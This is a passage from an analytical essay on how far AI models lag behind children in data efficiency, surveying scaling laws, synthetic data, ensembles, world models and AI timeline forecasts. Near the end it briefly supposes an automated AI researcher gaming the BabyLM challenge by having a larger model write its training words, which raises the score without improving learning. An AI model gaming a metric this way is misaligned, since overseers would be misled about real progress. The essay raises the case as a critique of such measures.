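| Farseer project, formula with k | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 |
| Videau and colleagues' own runs, original formula | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 |
| Videau and colleagues' own runs, formula with k | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 |

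All these figures are for a model whose size suits its data. Companies often train much smaller models on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 per parameter. According to the corrected formula, an infinitely large model could match it with about 90 billion tokens, roughly 170 times fewer. That is still about 2,000 times what an average five-year-old hears. So the preference for small models explains a good part of the largest ratios, but if the formula holds, increasing model size alone cannot reduce the data needed to what a child hears.

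### Very large models on very little text

The formula may not hold for anything like a human brain. An average five-year-old's 34 million words are about 45 million tokens, around a hundredth of the smallest training set behind the formula. The brain also has some 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest of those models had parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their main fit because the formula described them badly, and all five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The equivalent ratio for a five-year-old's brain is far lower, at less than one word per million synapses.

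*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that models in this range might learn differently. Its main evidence is a phenomenon called grokking. A small network learning arithmetic may first memorize the training examples and fail on all others. If training continues long enough, with a penalty on large parameters, the network sometimes switches to a general rule that works on new examples. The essay proposes training a model with 10 trillion to 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million words, while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters. The high rates should push the model out of solutions based on memorization. If this works, earlier scaling laws would not apply, because they describe models that never made the switch.

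Nobody has tried this at the proposed size, but Stanford researchers have tested a milder version. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get from only 200 million tokens of web text if computation is unlimited. With ordinary settings, making the model larger eventually made it worse, because it fitted the training text too closely. The researchers then used up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, which discourages memorization by shrinking the parameters a little at every step. With this change, the error kept falling as the model grew, up to the largest model they tried, which had 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times as many as the Chinchilla rule recommends for so little text.

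However, the error was approaching a limit. Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large model trained this way would match the best ordinary model with 2.29 times less text, and the largest model they trained had already saved a factor of 2.09. They saw no sign of a sudden switch to much better learning. The essay's proposal is still a guess, but these results don't rule it out, because it calls for models thousands of times larger and a different training schedule.

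### Repeating the text

The simplest way to save text is to use it again. Knoche's rule of thumb is that up to four passes over the same text are worth almost as much as an equal amount of new text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested how far this holds by training models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

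effective data = D + η × D′

Here D′ is the amount of repeated or paraphrased text, and η is the value of one token of that text relative to a new token. This value starts at 1 and falls as D′ grows, so the effective amount of data levels off no matter how many times the model trains on the text.

The most that repetition can achieve depends on the size of the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, their formula gives a limit equivalent to about five times the original text for a 600-million-parameter model, three times for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times for a 70-billion-parameter model. The last two figures are extrapolations, and the one for 70 billion parameters is a very long extrapolation. If they are roughly right, repetition helps less in larger models, which are the ones companies most want to improve.

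### Training several models on the same text

Kim and colleagues used their 200 million tokens more efficiently by training an ensemble, a group of models that are trained separately on the same text and whose predictions are averaged. The models start from different random parameters and process the text in different orders, so they learn somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what ordinary training would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers estimate that this figure would rise to 5.17 with infinitely many, infinitely large models.

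These factors are more significant than they may look, because the baseline of ordinary training already used repeated passes and a well-chosen model size. But they require a lot of computation. The best single 1.4-billion-parameter model made 8 passes over the text, and the recipe for ensembles doubles that to 16. Training five models this way takes ten times the computation of the single model and raises the factor only from 2.09 to 3.75.

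A single model can keep most of an ensemble's improvement and take much less compute to run. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight such models, and it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. Training the eight models still takes as much compute as before.

The gains in data efficiency seem to hold for somewhat larger amounts of text. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar factors. They expect the factors to stay about the same with much more text, because the curves for ordinary and improved training fall at nearly the same rate. If so, better training reduces the data needed by a fixed factor. Patel's idea that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether" could mean a far larger fixed factor or a curve that falls faster. The advantage would grow with the amount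 of data only if the curve falls faster.

Kim and colleagues' largest data-efficiency gain, 17.5 times, comes from a different kind of experiment, in which they trained a pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3 further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models scored 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests after 4 billion tokens, while the standard method scored 39.2 percent after 73 billion. Part of this gain came from using smaller batches and repeated passes over the data, which raised a single model's score from 30.6 to 35.8 percent on the same 4 billion tokens. The 73-billion-token run did not use these settings. The 17.5 figure also excludes the trillions of tokens used in the original pretraining, so it measures how efficiently an existing model can be adapted, not how efficiently one can be trained from scratch.

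### Text written by models

A model can also rewrite training text in other forms, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write up to 32 versions of each document in a 200-million-token collection. Training on the original and rewritten text together improved data efficiency by a factor of 1.48. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this to 1.64. The best method split each document into pieces and inserted explanations of how each piece leads to the next, which improved data efficiency by a factor of 1.80.

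The Llama model that wrote the new text was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the 200 million in the collection. Any measure of data efficiency should include those tokens, so this experiment cannot show that the collection alone is enough to produce the gain. The researchers expect the method to work also when the model that writes the new text is trained only on the original collection, if the collection is large enough to train a model that writes competently.

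Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoided the problem by training the model that generates new text on the same collection. They searched the collection for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program based on it, and trained the model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. They then gave the model documents from the collection and added its output to the training text. For example, it turned a discussion of coffeehouses in San Diego into an essay on espresso machines.

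With 10 billion tokens of real text, the method achieved 42 percent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have brought. With 50 billion tokens, it achieved 48 percent of the improvement from using all 482 billion. If accuracy rises by a similar amount each time the data doubles, the method was equivalent to having three to four times as much real text. All the final models trained on the same total number of tokens, but the comparison leaves out the computation needed to train the model that generated the extra text and to produce up to 125 billion tokens with it. In the smaller experiment, 15 percent of the generated documents contained factual errors, compared with 2 percent of the real ones.

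Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, confirmed that the model rewriting the training text does not need to be stronger than the model being trained. They started with 5 billion tokens. To rewrite the text, they used a model the same size as the final model and trained it only on those tokens. At every size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, models trained partly on rewritten text beat the best models trained on the original text alone. The researchers estimate that training on a rewritten token takes about two-thirds more computation than training on an original one when the rewriting model and the final model are the same size.

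This seems to conflict with Qin and colleagues' prediction that paraphrasing won't help models with 7 billion parameters or more. But Roberts and colleagues tested models only up to 3 billion parameters and had fewer than two tokens per parameter at that size, a shortage of data that favors rewriting. Neither study shows what would happen in a leading model, which has far more parameters and text.

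### Patterns without words

Some methods that reduce the data a model needs also reduce computation. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models on moving patterns before they saw any language. Each pattern was a 12-by-12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. A small network with random parameters determined how each cell changed at each step, depending on its neighbors. Every sequence followed a different rule, so the model could predict the next step only by inferring the rule from earlier steps.

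Models first trained on 164 million tokens of these patterns then learned from text 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, even counting the extra tokens. Training first on ordinary text helped less, even with ten times as many tokens. On one collection of educational web pages, the speedup rose from 1.3 for a 1.6-billion-parameter model to 1.6 for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on more text. The larger speedup is encouraging, but results on reasoning tests improved only slightly. For example, the share of grade-school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

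Training on the patterns seems to teach the model to find rules in sequences, a general skill it would otherwise have to learn from text. This resembles the inherited head start that some researchers attribute to children. So a small amount of artificial data can supply useful prior knowledge, although a factor of 1.6 is tiny compared with the data gap.

### Practice inside a learned model

The largest savings come from games. EfficientZero V2 needs only about two hours of real play in each Atari game because it also practices with its own predictions. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to Minecraft. It learned to simulate the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practiced inside that simulation. It was the first program to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of steps, without playing the real game during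 training. Earlier programs that learned from recordings did worse with 100 times as much data.

Dreamer 4 also needed few recordings of players' mouse and keyboard actions. Training with actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours of video taught it most of what it could learn about their effects from the full set. This could matter for robots, since video of people doing things is plentiful but records of their exact movements are not.

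A 100-fold saving would narrow the data gap considerably, but this one applies to a single game with fixed rules, and the program replaces real experience with a great deal of computation. Nobody has shown a comparable saving in learning language or general knowledge. The Zero-shot World Model also learned much more than earlier models from the same infant video, but only for skills that depend on how things move.

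### Whether the savings add up

The table compares the measured savings and their costs. The figure for bootstrapped pretraining assumes a steady gain from each doubling of the data.

| Method | Saving in data | Cost in computation |
|---|---|---|
| One large model with strong weight decay | 2.09 | 8 passes with a model 140 times the recommended size |
| Ensemble of five such models | 3.75 | about 10 times that of the single model |
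| Rewriting by an outside model | 1.48 to 1.80 | up to 32 new texts per document, plus the writer's training |
| Bootstrapped pretraining | about 3 to 4 | training a writer and generating 75 to 125 billion tokens |
| Cellular automata | 1.3 to 1.6 | less than ordinary training to the same error |
| Dreamer 4, in Minecraft | over 100 | extensive practice in a learned simulation |

Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take seven independent methods that each cut the data needed by a factor of 5.17, the largest estimate for language. The existing methods are not fully independent, since several of them get more out of the same text. In the 2026 experiments, having an outside model rewrite text still helped when combined with an ensemble, but training a model on text written by an earlier model of the same design did not. Nobody has combined all these methods in one large model and measured the total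 saving.

Most of the table supports Knoche's expectation that developers will save data by using more computation. The cellular automata are an exception and are consistent with Byrnes's hope of a discovery that saves both, but their saving is the smallest in the table.

### Contests and companies

Contests that fix the amount of training text are a good way to measure progress because every entrant faces the same limit. In the BabyLM challenge's 100-million-word track, which allows about ten passes through the text, the 2025 winner scored 77 percent on the grammar test BLiMP, and the best score in 2026 was 80.75 percent. In 2025, the winner with 100 million words scored 6 points higher than the winner with 10 million. At that rate, the gain of nearly 4 points from 2025 to 2026 is roughly what four times as much text would provide.

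This comparison is a weak basis for a yearly rate because it covers only one year and one skill, and it compares a winner chosen for its average over many tests with the best score on a single test. The 2026 score was also below the 86 percent that GPT-BERT reached in 2024 with hundreds of passes over its training data. World-knowledge scores in the same track barely changed in two years.

Other projects allow more computation. The catapulting essay cites NanoGPT Slowrun, which trains small language models on limited text, and the work on ensembles. Both use more parameters, many passes over the data and strong measures against memorization. The company Flapping Airplanes is looking for a method that needs far less data. Its funding shows that investors consider the problem worth working on, but it is not evidence of progress.

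### A sixfold yearly gain in something else

Forecasters sometimes cite a much faster trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more compute-efficient every year. This figure does not measure how much data a model needs.

Chinchilla shows how different compute efficiency and data efficiency can be. Hoffmann and colleagues report that it outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, using the same amount of computation but a quarter of the parameters and four times as much text. This gain in compute efficiency came from using more data.

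An algorithmic improvement does not save data and computation equally, even if it uses no extra text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with six times the computation should make both the model and the training set about 2.4 times as large, since 2.4 × 2.4 is about 6. An algorithm equivalent to six times the computation is therefore equivalent to about 2.4 times the data and a model 2.4 times as large. Treating it as six times the data wrongly attributes the gain from model size to data.

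### What extrapolation would give

If the amount of data needed for a given skill falls by a constant factor r every year, a gap of size G closes after

log G / log r

years. The table applies this to a gap of 1,000, to a gap of 100,000, and to the 330,000-fold gap between Llama 3 and an average five-year-old.

| Yearly improvement | Gap of 1,000 | Gap of 100,000 | Gap of 330,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
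| 1.5 times | 17 years | 28 years | 31 years |
| 2 times | 10 years | 17 years | 18 years |
| 6 times | 4 years | 6 years | 7 years |

The date when the gap closes depends much more on the rate of improvement than on the size of the gap. Starting from the end of 2026, a 100,000-fold gap would close around 2033 at the highest rate and around 2055 at the lowest. At the highest rate, a gap 100 times smaller would close only two or three years earlier.

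None of these rates is established. The sixfold rate measures compute efficiency, and the twofold rate is an illustration that isn't based on a series of measurements. To establish a rate, researchers would have to choose a skill and find the least data that each year's best method needed to teach it. Companies have had little reason to do this while new text was cheap. Patel wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that it was unclear whether training had become much more sample-efficient in recent years. If sample efficiency did not improve at all, the gap would never close.

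Progress may also not continue at a constant rate. The savings from repetition and ensembles approach limits, and progress could slow once the easy improvements are used up. A discovery of the kind Byrnes expects could instead close most of the gap at once. The formula is therefore more useful for checking what a forecast assumes than for making one. For example, if the starting gap is 100,000, steady progress would have to be more than tenfold a year for machines to learn language from a child's input by 2030.

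### Learning new tasks

Adaptation efficiency has recently improved much faster. The best evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then finish in few moves compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1 percent.

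By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives a score of 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Changing the software around the model thus raised its score by about 30 points, so the scores depend on more than how well the model learns.

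These results weaken the claim that current models cannot learn an unfamiliar task from a little experience. In eight months, models went from failing almost completely to solving most of a test designed to measure this ability. But the test's games are small and give quick feedback, so the scores are weaker evidence about learning a profession or controlling a robot.

The results also don't show that the models needed less data overall. A developer can train a model on thousands of other games, which teaches it how to explore and test guesses. The model then needs fewer moves in a new game, but only because it practiced more beforehand. To find out whether the learning method itself had improved, researchers would have to train an older and a newer design on the same data and compare how quickly each learned the new games.

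## How much timelines depend on data efficiency

Most published AI timelines forecast what AI will be able to do, rather than how efficiently it will learn. They give a date when AI will match human experts or carry out AI research on its own, by any method, and not when it will learn a language from as little speech as a child hears. A model could match experts or automate research after training on more text than a person could hear in a million years. The data gap between models and children would delay these milestones only if the work itself requires efficient learning, or if developers run short of suitable data first.

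### What the dates refer to

Even among forecasts of ability, the dates often refer to different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates the time until an AI system has a particular capability from the time until it changes the physical world, and from the time until people can no longer control what happens. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses three milestones, all of them capabilities:

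- **Automated Coder.** A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is better than top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

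The table compares forecasts from four publications. Two are the project's own, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The other two are Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion with the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil.

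| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50 percent chance before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
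| Patel | November 2026 | At least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The November figures from the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. None of the milestones limits how much data the AI may use.

### The lifetime anchor

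The human learner has a much larger role in an older forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. Epoch AI explains that Cotra treated the brain as a "proof of concept". The amount of computation that "trained" the brain should be enough to train a general intelligence. But it isn't obvious what counts as the brain's training, so Cotra worked out six versions of the estimate.

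The lifetime anchor counts only what one brain does while its owner grows up. Cotra assumed that a brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second and that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10^15 calculations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 calculations

Byrnes notes in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that this much computation cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra thought that engineers would need more than the brain does, and raised the central estimate a thousandfold, to 10^27, for four reasons:

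- AI models already trained on far more than a lifetime of experience. GPT-3 had about 100 lifetimes of reading, and the StarCraft program AlphaStar had about 10,000 lifetimes of play.
- A model that needs more calculations per second usually has more parameters, and more parameters require more data. A tenfold inefficiency in running the model therefore becomes roughly a hundredfold inefficiency in training it.
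- Human-made devices tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts, and training resembles manufacturing.
- Babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. Engineers would have to find a way to build these in, or the model would have to learn them.

Cotra called the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary and put a wide range around it. According to Byrnes, the lifetime anchor received only 5 percent of the weight in the final forecast. Cotra gave more weight to versions that assume machines will go on learning about as inefficiently as they did in 2020. These use the formula

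training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of calculations per second of the model's experience. H is the number of seconds of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback. K × P^α is the number of these stretches of experience it needs, which grows with the number of parameters, P. For a model that uses somewhat more computation than the brain, the central estimates range from 10^31 to 10^38, depending mainly on H.

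Those estimates are 10 million to 100 trillion times the lifetime anchor. The compute needed to run the model accounts for only a factor of ten. The rest comes from the amount of experience the model needs, which is equal to between a million and ten trillion human lifetimes. In this framework, data efficiency matters more than almost anything else. A forecaster would have predicted transformative AI for the early 2020s if they expected machines to learn as efficiently as people, but not until training runs were at least ten million times larger if they expected no improvement.

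Cotra saw two ways the lifetime anchor could be right. A model much smaller than the brain might be enough if it could learn from feedback that came within seconds. Or a very large model might learn far more efficiently than the trends suggested, but Cotra knew of no plausible way to achieve that quickly. The low training cost the anchor implied was a reason to doubt it, because several companies could have paid for such a run and none had produced anything transformative.

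### After the anchor

Developers have since trained models with well over 10^24 calculations. At six calculations per parameter per token, training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^24, six times the lifetime anchor. Neither that model nor any larger one has learned language from a child's input, so matching the brain's total computation with current methods is not enough. This counts against the unadjusted anchor but has little bearing on Cotra's adjusted one, under which even a run of 10^27 calculations has only a 50 percent chance.

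It is also a poor test of whether machines could learn from a child's data, because the brain and the model use such different amounts of computation per word. Llama 3 used about 420 billion calculations per token. On Cotra's figure, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 calculations in 18 years. Using Patel's figure of 200 million words for an adult, that is nearly 3 quadrillion calculations per word, thousands of times as many. The comparison is crude because much of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and other tasks, but it fits Knoche's view that people make up for scarce data partly with computation.

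A closer test would spend 10^24 calculations on a few hundred million words. The Stanford ensembles trained on 200 million tokens had about the right amount of text, but by the same formula the largest used only about 10^20 calculations. Scaling that experiment up by a factor of several thousand would still use less computation than Llama 3 did. The Stanford results suggest that the error would level off long before that point, at least with the methods used in that experiment. A company could run the test at moderate cost, and whether or not the error leveled off, forecasters would learn more from it than from another record-sized training run on trillions of tokens.

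### Forecasts from trends

Recent timeline models mostly extrapolate from what AI can already do. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder, and when superintelligence will follow. One of its main inputs is the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, which METR, an AI evaluation organization, measures by how long the tasks take a person. In April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of this length from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the task length needed for full automation from three years of human work to one. These changes helped make the expected date for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier.

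The model has no separate variable for the amount of data and is built on the assumption that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland has guessed that treating data separately would lengthen the timeline a bit, particularly if model-written text turns out to be an unreliable substitute for real data.

This omission matters less for forecasts of coding progress, because the measured trend already includes any slowdown caused by a shortage of data. It matters more for forecasts of later progress in other kinds of work. Coding has plentiful examples and quick tests, so a shortage that appears only in other work wouldn't show up in a trend measured on coding tasks.

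*AI 2027* assumed AI companies would achieve humanlike learning along the way. In the scenario, a model called Agent-2 "never finishes learning" from January 2027, and AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence within that year. Replying to readers about the December 2025 model, one of its authors at the AI Futures Project expected continual learning perhaps two or three years later than in the scenario, shortly before AGI. Continual learning is related to data efficiency but isn't the same thing, because a model could update itself every night and still need thousands of examples for each new skill.

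The forecast has held up fairly well so far without a measure of data efficiency. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later revised that figure to about 75 percent.

The large change in November came from new evidence about the speed of research. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. Their forecast dates became earlier by a year or more, although nobody had discovered that models needed less data.

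### A direct discovery

If AI needs to learn like a person, researchers might discover how to make it do so. In Cotra's terms, this would lower the required computation from 10^31 or more toward 10^24, which large companies can already afford. The AI's arrival date would then depend mostly on when researchers make that discovery. Byrnes expects roughly this sequence.

So far, the Zero-shot World Model has greatly improved some visual skills, but measured reductions in the data needed for language are modest. Discovering how to learn from less data could also take a great deal of computation. Cotra's largest anchor applies if researchers must, in effect, rerun evolution to obtain abilities such as sample-efficient learning. It counts all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons, about 10^41 calculations. The range from 10^24 to 10^41 illustrates how little we can infer from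 humans about the computation needed to imitate them.

Better tools should at least let people try more ideas. Lambert (2026) argues in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that coding agents have made research much easier, so good ideas may become more valuable than skill at carrying them out. He expects models to be superhuman at running large clusters of processors within a few years. But he doubts that faster experiments will make the models "dramatically different in nature", as a model that learned like a child would have to be.

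### Inefficient researchers looking for an efficient method

In June, Patel described the companies' plan to have automated researchers solve sample efficiency, and he left open whether AI that learns so inefficiently could do it. He then thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November 13, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

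One of his two main reasons is that AI is already speeding up work inside the companies. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. These figures are better evidence of how much the companies rely on AI than of how much it contributes, but METR's estimate supports the same conclusion.

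The other reason is mathematics. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In the autumn of 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a single model with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. It solved or made progress on about one in eleven, which is an excellent rate when each attempt takes little effort and a proof can be checked.

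The philosopher Toby Ord objects that although AI has automated proof, there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants a recipe that measurably improves its models. Deep learning has advanced for fifteen years without much new theory. He mentions the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

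This kind of search works well for improving sample efficiency because an automated researcher can keep the training text the same, change the method and measure how well the new model predicts text it hasn't seen. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, also suggests measuring how fast a system masters a video game it has never played. Many of these experiments are small. The smaller Zero-shot World Model took 11 hours to train on 32 processors, so a company with 32,000 processors could test a thousand variations of it overnight. Current AI does best at tasks with plentiful data and quick feedback, and the search for sample-efficient methods is such a task.

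Cindy Wu, a critic Patel quotes, answers that finding a measure AI can't cheat on is most of the work. In the BabyLM challenge, for example, an automated researcher told to get the best score from 100 million words could have a much larger model write the words, which would raise the score without improving learning. Small experiments can also mislead. Some savings shrink in larger models, and the catapulting essay proposes a method that may work only at enormous size. Automated researchers would need a very large training run for each attempt to test such an idea.

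Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Patel finds this reassuring because the data improved mainly through filtering text and generating it with models, which AI researchers can do without experts in other fields. But if automated researchers keep doing this kind of work, they may mostly produce better data. That would make models more capable and could reduce the amount of text they need, but it wouldn't make them learn the way children do.

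Kokotajlo expects the data inefficiency of current AI to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research. His forecast requires better AI to find improvements fast enough for progress to keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude, even with a fixed supply of processors and real data. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. They disagree much more about this feedback loop than about how inefficient today's models are.

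### Spreading the cost of training

AI may also reach many milestones without learning efficiently. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who must read every public project on the code-sharing site GitHub to become a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for this training, because it would take longer than a lifetime and produce someone who could work on only one project at a time. But a company that trains a model this way can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

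The cost of each session is

training cost / number of sessions + cost of running the model

If training a model costs $1 billion and the model serves 10 billion sessions, training adds ten cents to the cost of each session. A method that cut the training cost a hundredfold would save less than ten cents a session. Users of a popular product would hardly notice the difference, which helps explain why companies have put so little effort into imitating how children learn.

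Cotra made a similar point in 2020 about tasks with quick feedback. Without relying on the lifetime anchor, she expected that methods much like those of the time could automate, or make much more efficient, more than 5 percent of economically valuable work, including customer service, routine programming and research assistance.

The Remote Labor Index measures how far this has gone outside mathematics and code. It is the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, reports 2.5 percent for the best agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, with no sign of a comparable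 fall in the data gap, though the best model still fell short of a professional on nearly three projects in five.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The contrast between the mathematics results and the freelance projects supports this view, although the rise in the index shows that AI is improving at open-ended work too. Patel also sees a gap at present, and said in November that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. But he disagrees with them about how long the gap will last, because he expects automated research to produce more general learners within about a year.

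He still thinks current models learn much worse than people do, but he has become more confident that they can do AI research anyway.

### Where scarce data would still slow progress

The cost-spreading argument works less well for knowledge specific to one workplace. A company might have only twelve records of how it handled a certain kind of dispute, and other companies' records wouldn't help much. A human employee would learn from those twelve. In his June essay, Patel counted software engineering among the jobs that often involve unfamiliar problems, and was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that models are getting better at unfamiliar problems, at least when feedback is quick.

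Robots have fewer examples to learn from and can't practice as easily. Practice inside a learned simulation could help, as it did for Dreamer 4 in Minecraft, but the simulation has to model things like wet cloth and loose screws accurately. Erdil expects robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, well before he expects full automation.

Inefficient learning is harder to make up for when experiments are slow. If a chemist needs 20 attempts to develop a new material and each takes a month, the work takes 20 months. A machine that learned a thousand times less efficiently would need 20,000 attempts, which would take 100 laboratories working at once 200 months, or almost 17 years. Running the machine faster wouldn't help, because the reactions would still take a month. In Cotra's formula, too, each useful piece of experience takes about 30 million times as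 long if feedback comes after a year instead of a second.

AI could reduce the number of attempts by reasoning from published results, or by simulating the chemistry well enough to skip most of the failures. That would count as better adaptation efficiency even if the model had needed trillions of tokens of pretraining. This will help more in some fields than in others, since a chemical reaction is easier to simulate well than a human body. Someone forecasting when AI research will be automated can leave out most of these delays, but someone forecasting the automation of all work, including nursing, farming and drug trials, has to estimate how many real attempts AI will need in each field.
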